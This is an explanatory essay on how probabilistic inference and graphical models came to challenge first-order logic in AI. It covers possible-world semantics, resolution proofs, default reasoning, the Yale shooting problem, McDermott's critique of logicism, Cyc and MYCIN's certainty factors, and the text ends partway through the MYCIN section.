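# Why probabilistic inference displaced first-order logic in AI, and what replaced graphical models in turn

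## Logical inference, probabilistic inference, and the claim that one replaced the other

Inference means drawing conclusions from facts, assumptions or observations. Two kinds matter most in the history of artificial intelligence (AI). Logical inference, or deduction, produces conclusions that must be true if the premises are true. Probabilistic inference calculates how likely each conclusion is, given inconclusive evidence.

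From the late 1950s to the 1980s, many AI researchers tried to make machines reason by writing knowledge in a formal language, above all first-order logic, and running a program that deduced further sentences from it. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the approaches that dominated the field from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics or probability. By the mid-1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl was developing Bayesian networks, which represent uncertain beliefs as a graph with probabilities attached, and leading researchers soon took up probabilistic methods. A common summary of this history is that probabilistic inference replaced logic and that graphical models, which include Bayesian networks, now dominate AI.

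Eugene Charniak, a specialist in language processing, defended a version of this view at AI@50, a 2006 conference marking the field's 50th anniversary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, Charniak declared logic-based AI moribund and the statistical approach the only promising one for the next 50 years. John McCarthy, who had first proposed logic as the language for AI, argued the other side. Charniak's forecast was about statistical methods in general, which need not involve graphical models.

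### Possible worlds, entailment and probability

Logical and probabilistic inference can both be defined in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is one complete way things could be, which fixes the truth of every sentence in the language. Stuart Russell develops both logic and probability from this idea in *Unifying Logic and Probability* (2015).

A language for describing a house with a burglar alarm might have only two basic sentences, "there is a burglary" and "the alarm sounds". Each can be true or false, so there are four possible worlds. The weights in the last column are invented and are used only for probabilistic inference.

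| World | Burglary | Alarm sounds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 0.009 |
| B | yes | no | 0.001 |
| C | no | yes | 0.020 |
| D | no | no | 0.970 |

Deduction does not use the weights. For example, the premises might be the rule "if there is a burglary, the alarm sounds" and the fact "there is a burglary". The rule excludes world B and the fact excludes C and D, which leaves only A, where the alarm sounds. The premises therefore entail that the alarm sounds, because entailment means that the conclusion is true in every possible world where the premises are true. In symbols, if T(α) is the set of worlds where the sentence α is true, then α entails β when T(α) ⊆ T(β).

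If the rule stays the same but the fact becomes "the alarm sounds", worlds A and C are both possible. There is a burglary in A but not in C, so the premises entail neither "there is a burglary" nor its denial. Someone who hears the alarm therefore can't determine whether there is a burglary by deduction from this rule alone.

Probability theory gives each world a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true, so the probability of a burglary is 0.009 + 0.001, or 1%. To take account of evidence, one discards the worlds it rules out and rescales the remaining weights so that they again add up to 1. Once the alarm sounds, only A and C remain, with a combined weight of 0.029. The posterior probability of a burglary, meaning its probability after the evidence, is A's share of that weight, 0.009/0.029, or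 about 31%. The general formula is P(α|β) = P(α and β)/P(β), which is defined only when P(β) is above zero.

World B, where the alarm fails during a burglary, keeps a small weight in the table, whereas the logical rule had to exclude it. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues, 2023) lists this sort of "rigidity" and "brittleness" among the features of classical logic that pushed researchers towards other formalisms. Logic and probability also handle new information differently. In logic, an extra premise can rule out worlds but never restore them, so everything the old premises entailed still follows. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, so the 31% drops again if the owner phones to say that the cat set off the alarm.

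Logical and probabilistic inference overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) points out that the definition of a probability function already uses classical logic. True and false correspond to probabilities 1 and 0, and if every premise of a valid argument has probability 1, so does its conclusion.

In 1966 Patrick Suppes proved a result for premises that are less than certain, which Ernest Adams later developed. If a sentence's uncertainty is defined as 1 minus its probability, the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is never greater than the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. With three premises, each having an uncertainty of 1/11, the conclusion has a probability of at least 8/11. With a hundred premises, each 99% certain, the sum reaches 1, so the result no longer guarantees the conclusion a probability above 0. Deduction is therefore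 quite safe for short arguments from nearly certain premises, but it can become unsafe as the number of premises grows. In this fairly precise sense, logic is a limiting case of probability, which already makes "replaced" seem too strong.

### First-order and propositional logic

The alarm example used propositional logic, whose basic sentences are true or false and have no inner parts. The words "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" turn these into longer sentences. Describing a street of three houses takes a separate burglary sentence and alarm sentence for each house, and three copies of the rule that connects them.

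First-order logic has names for objects, symbols for their properties and relations, and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). One sentence now does the work of the three copies:

∀h (Burglary(h) ⇒ Alarm(h))

The sentence "For every house h, if there is a burglary at h, the alarm at h sounds" covers any number of houses, including ones its author has never heard of.

A possible world for first-order logic therefore has to specify more: which objects exist, which object each name refers to, and which properties and relations hold among them. In Russell's example, a system stores two facts, that William's father is Bill and that Junior's father is Bill. Under ordinary database assumptions, Bill has exactly two children. In first-order logic he has at least one, because William and Junior could be two names for the same person, and he could have any number of other children the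 facts don't mention.

When the objects are known and finite in number, a first-order rule can be translated into propositional logic by writing out a copy for each object. This is called grounding, and it can make the rules much longer. Russell estimates that the rules of chess take about one page in first-order logic, about 100,000 pages in propositional logic, and 10^38 pages in the language of finite automata, which, unlike propositional logic, cannot break a situation into separate facts.

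The number of possible worlds is a problem for probability too. Three houses, each with a burglary sentence and an alarm sentence, give 2^6 = 64 possible worlds. Thirty houses give 2^60, more than a billion billion. Nobody can write down or add up that many weights, so for a long time the definition of probability given above was useless for building a reasoning machine.

### What a graphical model is

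A probabilistic graphical model specifies all those weights without listing them. It is a graph in which each node is an uncertain quantity, such as whether the alarm at number 4 sounds, and an edge between two nodes allows for a direct dependence between them. Most of the model's content is in the missing edges. *A Brief Introduction into Bayesian Networks*, from the Dutch research group SNN, defines a missing edge as an assumption of conditional independence.

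Suppose an earthquake can set off the alarms at two houses on the same street. The modeller draws an arrow from "earthquake" to each alarm and no arrow between the alarms. Hearing one alarm gives some reason to suspect an earthquake, and so to expect the other alarm. The missing arrow means that someone who already knows whether there was an earthquake learns nothing more about one alarm from hearing the other. This assumption about the street could be false. If burglars tend to work from door to door, for example, the model needs another connection.

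The modeller then attaches numbers to the graph to specify how each quantity depends on its neighbours. Together, the graph and numbers define a single joint distribution, which gives a weight to every possible world. When many edges are missing, this description is exponentially smaller than a full list of the weights. Michael Jordan's *Graphical Models* gives the two most common forms as Bayesian networks, which are directed graphs without cycles, and undirected graphs.

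In *What's the difference between PGMs & Neural Networks?*, a 2024 lecture at the University of Edinburgh, Antonio Vergari stresses that graphical models cleanly separate a model's assumptions from the method of inference. A critic can look at the graph and dispute an arrow without knowing which algorithm will compute the answers. Graphical models in their basic form are also propositional. A Bayesian network has a fixed set of variables, so a modeller who wants to add a house must add its nodes or write a program that does so. *Unifying Logic and Probability* starts from this limitation, and *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI* (2023) extends the point to probabilistic models generally, even though people apply them to a world of objects and relations. Researchers who moved from first-order logic to Bayesian networks could represent uncertainty but could no longer state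 a rule once for all objects.

### Three claims inside one

The common summary contains three claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

1. Logical deduction lost its central place in AI.
2. Probability took that place.
3. Graphical models are the form in which probability rules AI today.

The claim about graphical models is the weakest. As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose numerical weights a training procedure sets from data. They contain no explicit graphical model. Most systems that write text do give a probability for each next word (or word fragment) based on all the words before it. One could draw this as a Bayesian network, but every word would have an arrow from every earlier word. With no edge missing, the graph would express no independence assumptions, which are what make a graphical model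 informative. Pearl also had in mind models whose relationships human experts define. The weights in these neural networks, as Haigh observes, do not correspond in any documented way to particular pieces of knowledge.

How well the claim about probability holds up depends on what counts as probabilistic inference. A language model outputs a probability distribution, and its training relies on probability theory, but whether it does anything like reweighting possible worlds in light of evidence is a separate and much harder question. The encyclopedia's account of AI divides the alternatives to logic into two camps, one built on explicit probabilistic formalisms such as Bayesian networks and the other on neural networks. Evidence that logic declined therefore does not by itself show that Bayesian networks, or even probability, replaced it.

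### What "dominates" could mean

A method can dominate research, dominate the systems people use, or be the better account of reasoning, and each of these claims needs a different kind of evidence.

Paper counts offer some evidence about research. In 2019 MIT Technology Review published *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, which tracked the words in the abstracts of every paper in the AI section of a large preprint server up to November 2018. Among the 100 most common words, those tied to hand-coded knowledge, such as "logic", "constraint" and "rule", fell most, while "data", "network" and "performance" rose most. This supports the claim that logic declined, but gives less support to the claim that graphical models replaced it. The analysis describes Bayesian networks as one of several popular techniques, alongside support vector machines and evolutionary algorithms,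 before neural networks pulled ahead in the 2010s. The papers begin in 1993, five years after Pearl's main book, so the counts cannot show the original turn from logic to probability.

Later studies agree about the direction of the change. *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (2025), which examines papers from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS from 1987 to 2019, treats it as common knowledge that Bayesian methods rose while neural networks were out of favour, then declined in relative terms when neural networks returned. The study tests its own method against this history, so the account is more informed opinion than measurement. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found abrupt surges in research at five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025 on language models, diffusion models (which generate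 images and other data by removing noise step by step) and models that combine vision with language.

Logic looks more prominent in journals than at conferences, however. According to *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), journal articles lean towards topics like expert systems and fuzzy logic (in which truth comes in degrees), while conference papers lean towards robotics and deep learning.

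Published papers are a poor guide to which methods are in use. After the market for expert systems collapsed, companies kept automating decisions with hand-written rules but renamed the practice "business logic", as Haigh recounts, and much of it was therefore no longer labelled AI. Vaishak Belle writes in *On the relevance of logic for AI* that propositional and first-order logic are still the underlying language of databases, automated planning and the verification of hardware and software. Delgrande and colleagues point to SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary of more than 350,000 concepts used in over 80 countries, for which logical reasoners work out which concepts fall under which. They also cite Google's knowledge graph, which held 500 billion facts in 2020, though storing and looking up facts involves far less deduction than McCarthy hoped for. These writers are specialists in logic-based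 AI arguing for their own field, yet they concede that its progress has not kept pace with that of statistical methods. There is no agreed measure for comparing the use of a clinical vocabulary with that of a chatbot, and a ranking by number of users would differ from a ranking by number of decisions made.

Which kind of inference is the better account of reasoning depends partly on the task, and counting papers or users can't settle it. Seeing a thousand white swans makes it likely that all swans are white but doesn't prove it. Mathematicians want proof, which is one reason researchers now pair neural networks with programs that check proofs. A householder woken by an alarm has to act without proof, on a probability of 31%. Belle argues that it is a misconception to see logic and probabilistic learning as opposed, and the shared definition in terms of possible worlds gives this view some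 support. But that definition sets a standard for correct answers without supplying a practical way to compute them. A neural network might reach the right answer in a way that nobody can describe as either kind of inference, and probability theory might be the right standard for reasoning under uncertainty even if no system in use computes the probabilities exactly.

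## First-order logic as the language of AI, and where it failed, 1958 to 1990

### Why McCarthy chose logic

In 1958 McCarthy proposed the advice taker, a program that would store facts as sentences in a formal language and choose actions by deducing consequences from them. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had already written the Logic Theory Machine, which proved theorems, but they had built their rules of thumb for finding proofs into its code. McCarthy wanted to express even these rules as sentences, so that anyone could improve the advice taker by giving it new sentences, without knowing much about how it worked.

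McCarthy explained the attraction of expressing facts in logic in *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987). Someone who supplies a fact in logical form doesn't have to know which program will use it, or for what. "The bridge is closed on Sundays" could help one program plan a route and another answer a tourist's question. Programmers usually wrote such facts into procedures instead, which McCarthy called "education by brain surgery". A fact written into a route-planning procedure is of no use for anything else.

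Delgrande and colleagues add two practical advantages. People can correct a stored fact without changing the part of the system that draws conclusions, and the system can justify an answer by listing the facts and steps behind it. For example, it might report that it rejected an effective drug because the patient is allergic to that class of drugs. The drawback they mention is that general reasoning is slower. A specialised algorithm finds the shortest path through a network faster than a general reasoner that starts from the definition of "shortest path".

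First-order logic can state rules concisely because it has variables. Russell estimated that the rules of chess take about one page in first-order logic and 100,000 pages in propositional logic. In *Unifying Logic and Probability*, the formula On(p, c, x, y, t) means that piece p of colour c is on square x, y at move t, so one rule about rooks covers every rook, square and move. Propositional logic has no variables, so it needs a separate basic sentence for each combination. Six kinds of piece, two colours, 64 squares and 100 moves require 76,800 basic sentences, not counting the rules.

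Almost 30 years later, the hope of stating a fact once and using it for any purpose was still unfulfilled. McCarthy conceded in 1987 that the axioms in existing systems held only within the narrow domain of one program, so other programs usually couldn't use them. He called a database of general facts about the world that any program could use "still a goal".

### A proof by resolution

A computer needs a mechanical procedure to derive conclusions from such sentences. Alan Robinson published the most influential one, resolution, in 1965. A program using resolution assumes that the desired conclusion is false and tries to show that this contradicts the premises.

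Suppose the premises are "all birds fly", "all penguins are birds" and "Opus is a penguin", and the question is whether Opus flies. The program first rewrites everything as clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. "If x is a bird, x flies" means the same as "x is not a bird, or x flies". In symbols, this is ¬Bird(x) ∨ Flies(x), where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". A variable in a clause stands for any object, so the program can leave out the "for all".

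| Line | Clause | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬Bird(x) ∨ Flies(x) | All birds fly |
| 2 | ¬Penguin(y) ∨ Bird(y) | All penguins are birds |
| 3 | Penguin(Opus) | Opus is a penguin |
| 4 | ¬Flies(Opus) | Denial of the conclusion |
| 5 | ¬Bird(Opus) | Lines 1 and 4, with x = Opus |
| 6 | ¬Penguin(Opus) | Lines 2 and 5, with y = Opus |
| 7 | (empty) | Lines 3 and 6 |

Each new line comes from two clauses, one containing a statement and the other its negation. The program strikes out both and joins whatever is left into a new clause. Line 1 contains Flies(x) and line 4 contains ¬Flies(Opus), so the program first replaces x with Opus to make them match. Finding a replacement that makes two expressions match is called unification. Striking out the matching pair leaves only ¬Bird(Opus), which becomes line 5.

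Lines 3 and 6 contradict each other, and striking them out leaves an empty clause, one with no alternatives. A clause is true only if at least one of its alternatives is true, so the empty clause can't be true. Lines 1 to 4 therefore can't all be true, so Opus flies in every possible world where the three premises are true.

Opus is a penguin, and penguins don't fly. To capture this, someone might add the clause ¬Penguin(z) ∨ ¬Flies(z), which together with line 3 gives ¬Flies(Opus). But lines 1, 2 and 3 still give Flies(Opus), so the program can now derive the empty clause from the premises alone.

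Once the true sentence about penguins is added, the program can prove anything, so its proofs are no longer reliable on any subject. To prove that the Moon is made of cheese, it adds the clause "the Moon is not made of cheese" and then derives the empty clause from the penguin sentences alone. It can prove just as easily that the Moon is not made of cheese. The definition of entailment has the same consequence, because no possible world makes all the premises true, so none makes the premises true and the conclusion false.

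### Why the search for a proof may not end

Robinson proved that resolution is complete. If a set of clauses is contradictory, some sequence of steps leads to the empty clause, and a program that tries all the steps in a systematic order will eventually find it. But if the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, the program may run forever.

Suppose a program's only premise is that anyone with a happy parent is happy, or ¬Happy(parent(x)) ∨ Happy(x), and a user asks it whether Ann is happy. The program starts from the denial, ¬Happy(Ann), and derives ¬Happy(parent(Ann)), then ¬Happy(parent(parent(Ann))), and so on through Ann's ancestors. It never reaches the empty clause and never runs out of new clauses to derive. A person can see at once that this search will never succeed, and a programmer could write the program to detect this particular loop.

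In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can determine, in every case, whether a conclusion follows from a set of first-order sentences. Turing's argument relies on the fact that first-order sentences can describe how any given program runs, and that they entail "this program stops" exactly when it does stop. A general test for entailment would therefore reveal whether any program stops. Turing had shown that no such test can exist, because one could write a program that applies the test to itself, then runs forever if the result is that it stops, and stops otherwise. Logicians call first-order logic semi-decidable because a program can confirm every conclusion that follows but can't recognise every one that doesn't. A user whose prover has run for an hour without success therefore can't tell whether it will soon find a proof or whether no proof exists.

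The number of possible steps was probably the more common obstacle in practice. Suppose a program starts with 100 clauses and one pair in ten can be resolved (an invented but plausible figure). The first round adds about 500 clauses. The second brings the total to nearly 18,000 and the third to about 16 million. Almost none of these clauses are relevant to the question, and an interesting proof may take dozens of rounds.

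In 1969 Cordell Green tried to use a resolution prover as a general problem solver. *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* describes the experience as unsuccessful and connects it with the move to more restricted uses of logic, such as the planning system STRIPS. According to McCarthy, programs generated many useless conclusions before reaching the right one because nobody yet knew how to control the reasoning well. Better control also has limits, because some simple facts have no short resolution proof for a search to find. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that even the shortest resolution proof that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole when there are only n holes grows exponentially with n.

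One response was to use only part of the language. The programming language Prolog, from the early 1970s, relies on Horn clauses. A Horn clause has at most one alternative without a "not" in front of it. All the clauses about Opus are Horn clauses. A programmer who sticks to them can largely predict how a deduction will proceed. But "the burglar left by the door or the window" is not a Horn clause, and McCarthy doubted that Prolog would dominate AI as some of its advocates hoped. Modern provers and solvers search far more efficiently, but Church and Turing's result still applies to them. Delgrande and colleagues still list undecidability and intractability among the problems of their field. They write that, to get answers in a reasonable time, builders often accept a procedure that misses some valid conclusions, or even one that draws some invalid ones.

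### Exceptions and default reasoning

A faster computer would not have fixed the rule "all birds fly", which wrongly implies that Opus, a penguin, flies. Changing the rule to "all birds except penguins fly" would still leave out ostriches and sparrows with broken wings, and the list of exceptions has no natural end.

Even with a complete list of exceptions, a program could conclude that Tweety the canary flies only after proving that Tweety is not injured, not newly hatched, not covered in oil and so on. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a canary can't prove any of this, but would still be right to expect Tweety to fly.

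This is called the qualification problem. McCarthy's example was using a boat to cross a river. An author could list the common reasons a boat might not get across, such as a leak or missing oars. But people also recognise obstacles they would never have thought to list, such as a fence down the middle of the river.

Classical logic is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. In everyday reasoning, people draw conclusions and withdraw them when they learn more. McCarthy pointed out that if you learn that someone owns a car, you may conclude that you could ask them for a lift, but you drop the idea on hearing that the car is being repaired.

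From the late 1970s several researchers, including McCarthy, tried to extend logic to do the same. Raymond Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, allows rules such as "if x is a bird, and it is consistent to believe that x flies, then believe that x flies". This rule correctly concludes that Tweety flies. If the premises include that penguins don't fly, it is inconsistent to believe that Opus, a penguin, flies, so the rule doesn't apply to Opus and no contradiction arises.

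Defaults can conflict, however. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, use the standard example. Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans are typically not, and Richard Nixon was both. Applying either rule blocks the other, so there are two consistent sets of beliefs, which Reiter called extensions, and Nixon is a pacifist in only one. A program that concludes only what holds in every extension can't conclude whether Nixon was a pacifist. That seems right here, since the premises give no reason to prefer either answer.

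McCarthy's own method was circumscription. A programmer writes that birds fly unless they are abnormal, and the program draws conclusions only from the possible worlds in which the set of abnormal things is as small as the premises allow. If Tweety is a bird and nothing in the premises suggests that Tweety is abnormal, Tweety is normal in all of those worlds, so the program concludes that Tweety flies.

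Default reasoning made computation harder. Before a program can apply a default, it has to establish that the contrary can't be proved, and no general procedure can do that for first-order logic. Full default logic therefore isn't even semi-decidable.

Probability offered another way of handling exceptions. "Most birds fly" lets us confidently expect that Tweety flies while allowing that Opus may not. Some builders of expert systems were already attaching numbers called certainty factors to their rules. In 1987, McCarthy considered probability but set it aside because nobody had yet worked out "exactly what probabilistic sentences should be used". Pearl published his main book on Bayesian networks the following year.

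### The Yale shooting problem

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, at Yale, noticed that few people had checked whether the new logics gave the right answers on practical problems. They tested them on the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had identified in 1969 and which these logics were supposed to handle well.

Suppose John wakes up and then eats breakfast. In first-order logic, we can't conclude that he is still awake unless someone has written a sentence stating that eating breakfast doesn't put people to sleep. Describing an ordinary morning would take a huge number of such sentences, one for each fact that each event doesn't change. McCarthy proposed a single general rule instead, under which a fact that is true before an event is still true afterwards unless it is abnormal with respect to that event. Circumscription would then minimize the abnormalities.

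Hanks and McDermott tested this on a story about a gun. They wrote T(f, s) for "fact f is true in situation s", RESULT(e, s) for the situation that event e leads to when it happens in s, and AB(f, e, s) for "fact f is abnormal with respect to event e in situation s". Four axioms describe the story:

1. T(ALIVE, S0). The person is alive at the start.
2. ∀s T(LOADED, RESULT(LOAD, s)). After a loading event, the gun is loaded.
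3. ∀s (T(LOADED, s) ⇒ AB(ALIVE, SHOOT, s) ∧ T(DEAD, RESULT(SHOOT, s))). Shooting a loaded gun kills the person, which is an abnormality because being alive doesn't persist through the shot. (The symbol ∧ means "and".)
4. ∀f, e, s (T(f, s) ∧ ¬AB(f, e, s) ⇒ T(f, RESULT(e, s))). Facts persist unless they are abnormal with respect to the event.

Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person. These events lead to situations S1, S2 and S3 respectively. The person should be dead in S3.

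Every version of the story contains at least one abnormality. If nothing were abnormal before the shot, the gun would still be loaded in S2, and axiom 3 would then make the person's staying alive abnormal with respect to the shot. Two different versions reach that minimum of one.

| | Intended story | Unintended story |
|---|---|---|
| After loading (S1) | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting (S2) | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
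| After shooting (S3) | Dead | Alive |
| Only abnormality | Being alive doesn't persist through the shot | Being loaded doesn't persist through the wait |

In the unintended story, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. The axioms neither mention nor forbid this, and it avoids a later abnormality because a shot from an unloaded gun is harmless. Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so both are minimal. A program may conclude only what is true in both stories, so all it can conclude about the person in S3 is that they are either alive or dead.

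Unlike the Nixon case, this one has a right answer, and the logic fails to derive it. Hanks and McDermott showed that Reiter's default logic and another non-monotonic logic, which McDermott had developed with Jon Doyle, fail in the same way. The problem also appeared when they represented time differently. The axioms looked natural, and it took careful analysis of a four-line theory to show that they didn't have the expected consequences.

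People prefer the intended story because they reason forwards in time. They assume that each event is normal until something forces them to think otherwise, so abnormalities come as late as possible. Yoav Shoham devised a logic that builds in this preference, and Vladimir Lifschitz revised circumscription so that an author could specify the order in which to minimise abnormalities. Both approaches give the intended story in the gun example. Andrew Baker and Matthew Ginsberg later proposed instead, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, that whether a situation is abnormal shouldn't depend on how it came about. They mention the "flurry of responses" to the problem that preceded theirs.

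McCarthy took the quick solutions as a sign of health. Hanks and McDermott had anticipated this defence. Circumscription was supposed to be a simple addition to first-order logic that would work for any subject, but now someone had to decide which worlds to prefer in each kind of problem and then find an axiom to match. "The real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion", they wrote, and logic was only the notation for it. Even the preference for late abnormalities isn't generally right, because if years pass before the shot, it is reasonable to suppose that someone has unloaded the gun.

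Their argument has held up better than the gun example, which is no longer a difficulty. Delgrande and colleagues, who work on these logics, wrote in 2023 that making sure a system draws the correct default conclusions remains a challenge. They add that, arguably, nobody yet knows how to fully represent and reason with "birds normally fly" and "penguins normally do not fly". A probabilistic model could give a very low probability to the story in which the gun unloads itself, instead of treating the two stories as equals. Someone would still have to supply that probability and know that it should increase with the length of the wait.

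### McDermott's critique and the replies

By 1986 McDermott had lost faith in a programme to which he had contributed for years. "A Critique of Pure Reason", which circulated that year and appeared in *Computational Intelligence* in 1987 with a set of replies, criticises this programme, which he calls logicism. Logicists held that programs need a great deal of knowledge, that researchers can and should write this knowledge down before they write the programs, and that logic is the language to write it in. In 1978 Hayes had called for researchers to formalise in this way everything ordinary people know about the physical world. McDermott argued that progress had been meagre because the project rested on the false assumption that most reasoning is deduction, or close to it.

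McDermott wrote that "very few interesting inferences are deductions." For example, someone who finds an empty soda cup may try to work out how it got there. The evidence doesn't entail any one explanation, so the reasoner looks for the most plausible one.

*Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), an unsigned reply that survives among McCarthy's computer files, argues that the question should instead be which inferences deduction can usefully carry out. Someone who has never studied geometry may see intuitively that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles. That inference became a deduction once mathematicians had developed deductive geometry, and commonsense inferences about the physical world might become deductions in the same way. The reply is fair, but by its own account each such advance would take many years of "painfully slow progress".

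In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), McCarthy grants that explaining the soda cup takes something besides deduction, but insists that it takes deduction as well. A person who drops a barometer off a building and times the fall can deduce the building's height from a physics formula, but needs common sense to choose the formula and decide what to time.

McCarthy conceded that nobody had yet succeeded in writing knowledge down before deciding how a program would use it, because nobody had a general enough formalism. He also thought Hayes was on the wrong track, and that finding the right one would take years and probably "a touch of genius". So the two men disagreed less about the state of the field than about its prospects. McCarthy expected logicists to keep trying as long as logic was "the only game in town", and he expected anyone who invented a rival language for common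 sense to end up reintroducing most of logic.

Others thought McDermott had not gone far enough. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, take up an example from the critique in which a program must work out whether a paper clip could serve as a key ring. The program needs facts about wire, holes and bending, which an author could write as logical sentences. But it also has to find the few facts that matter and combine them in a useful order. They argue that deduction can be used to check that each step is sound, but not to propose or rank steps.

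One defence of logicism was to add a meta-theory, a second body of sentences that tells the program how to use the first. McDermott replied that a meta-theory powerful enough to do this would amount to ordinary programming, so "we might as well admit that we are programming after all". Bobrow and Stefik saw nothing wrong with programming, provided it follows clear principles. They also rejected writing down the knowledge before building the program. In their experience building expert systems, much of what an expert knows isn't in any textbook and emerges only when the expert watches an unfinished program make mistakes.

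Doyle (1987) argued in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* that logicists had misunderstood reasoning. They saw it as filling in a structure of sentences that already follow from one another, but Doyle saw it as something an agent does and should do for good reasons. Most valid deductions aren't worth making. From "it is raining" one can deduce "it is raining or the Moon is made of cheese", and then keep adding alternatives forever. Which deductions are worth the effort depends on what the agent wants, so one agent could be clever and another useless even if they had the same beliefs. Doyle treated a default as a preference for making a certain assumption, and a program can act on that preference without first proving that nothing contradicts the assumption. He kept one part of the logicist method, specifying what a program should know before building it, and wanted to specify its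 preferences and plans too.

Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, teasingly compares McDermott to the disillusioned Communist who becomes fiercer than any born conservative, then concedes that McDermott is too reasonable for the comparison to fit. Israel wants to settle first what logicism is. Carl Hewitt of MIT found McDermott's critique somewhat superficial. Hewitt (1986), in a draft reply titled *Metacritique of McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, sees inconsistency as the root problem that McDermott missed. Opus caused this problem on a small scale, and it becomes harder to avoid as more people add sentences.

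McDermott saw programming, with no general theory of reasoning behind it, as the alternative to logicism. Doyle's alternative was a theory of rational action, in which probabilities appear only as one kind of belief among the things an agent reasons from. The case against logic as a complete account of reasoning was quite strong by 1987, but these arguments don't amount to a case for probability, let alone for graphical models.

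### Cyc, the long test of hand-written knowledge

A logicist could answer all of this by saying that nobody had yet written down enough knowledge. Douglas Lenat spent almost 40 years trying to do so. His earlier programs, AM and Eurisko, had searched for new mathematical concepts and new rules of thumb. They made promising discoveries at first but then stalled, and Lenat concluded that a program needs a huge stock of common sense before it can keep learning. In 1984 he left Stanford for MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, to build that stock in a project called Cyc.

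Cyc's staff wrote down the common knowledge that authors leave out because every reader has it. Lenat (1995) gives examples: people have to be awake to eat; half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table; and you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. The last example holds only "usually", so Cyc faced the problem of exceptions from the start.

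According to the IT History Society, Lenat estimated in 1986 that building Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years, though another account of the same estimate gives at least 1,000 person-years. Cyc had about a million rules and assertions by 1994, when Lenat moved the work into a company, Cycorp, and about 24.5 million by 2017. Yuxi Liu, in a 2025 essay quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), puts the final total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

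These figures suggest that typing in knowledge wasn't the bottleneck. The lower estimate from 1986 implies about 700 rules per person-year, while the final total implies about 15,000 assertions per person-year. The comparison is rough, because an "assertion" may be much smaller than a "rule". But the project ended up with 120 times as many entries as Lenat had expected to need, and it still hadn't reached its goal. Lenat had predicted that once Cyc had enough knowledge, it would start to learn for itself by reading ordinary text and carrying out experiments. According to Liu, Lenat repeatedly announced that this was close, but it never happened.

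There are few measured results to weigh against Cyc's cost. Cyc never ran on public benchmarks, so nobody can say how its common sense compared with that of other systems. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported its commercial launch after 31 years of work, and Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* names the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among its customers, with uses such as detecting insider trading. Liu argues that the known commercial uses relied on standard methods from expert systems, data integration and information retrieval, and finds no evidence that common sense gave Cyc an advantage over ordinary competitors. Customers kept Cycorp in business for decades, which is unusual for a small technology company and shows that it sold something useful, though perhaps not what Lenat had set out to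 build.

Pedro Domingos, a specialist in machine learning, called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI" (quoted in *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense*, 2016). Liu also concludes that it failed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic methods, is kinder. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, he acknowledges that many people write Cyc off, but credits Lenat with being the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica, never managed to use Cyc, but in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) he calls it a "magnificent experiment" whose main lesson was the need to go beyond logic.

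That lesson may be too broad. Cyc assumed both that people could write down common sense by hand and that a machine could reason well by deduction from what they wrote, and its record doesn't clearly show which assumption failed. It is strong evidence against the first, at least with the funding and labor anyone has been willing to commit. But a hand-built probabilistic model would also need people to write down common sense, and to assign probabilities to it.

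Lenat defended logical reasoning until his death in 2023. In one of his last papers, according to Stanford Magazine, he proposed building a common-sense engine like Cyc into large language models to make systems such as ChatGPT more trustworthy and predictable.

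## From certainty factors to Bayesian networks, 1975 to 1995

### How MYCIN combined evidence

MYCIN was an expert system, written at Stanford in the 1970s, that recommended antibiotics for meningitis and blood infections. Its rules came from doctors, who hedged them by saying that a finding "suggests" some organism or "lends credence to" it, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the MYCIN team's own account. The team first considered using probabilities. But medical programs that did so usually relied on what critics called "idiot Bayes", which assumes that a patient has exactly one of the listed diseases and that symptoms are independent of one another given the disease.

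Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan published their alternative in 1975. Each rule has a certainty factor between −1 and 1, which measures how much the evidence should change belief in the conclusion. A positive factor raises belief, a negative one lowers it, and 1 amounts to proof. When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, MYCIN combines them into

x + y − xy

so factors of 0.5 and 0.9 give 0.95. When the conclusion of one rule is the premise of the next, MYCIN multiplies the factors.

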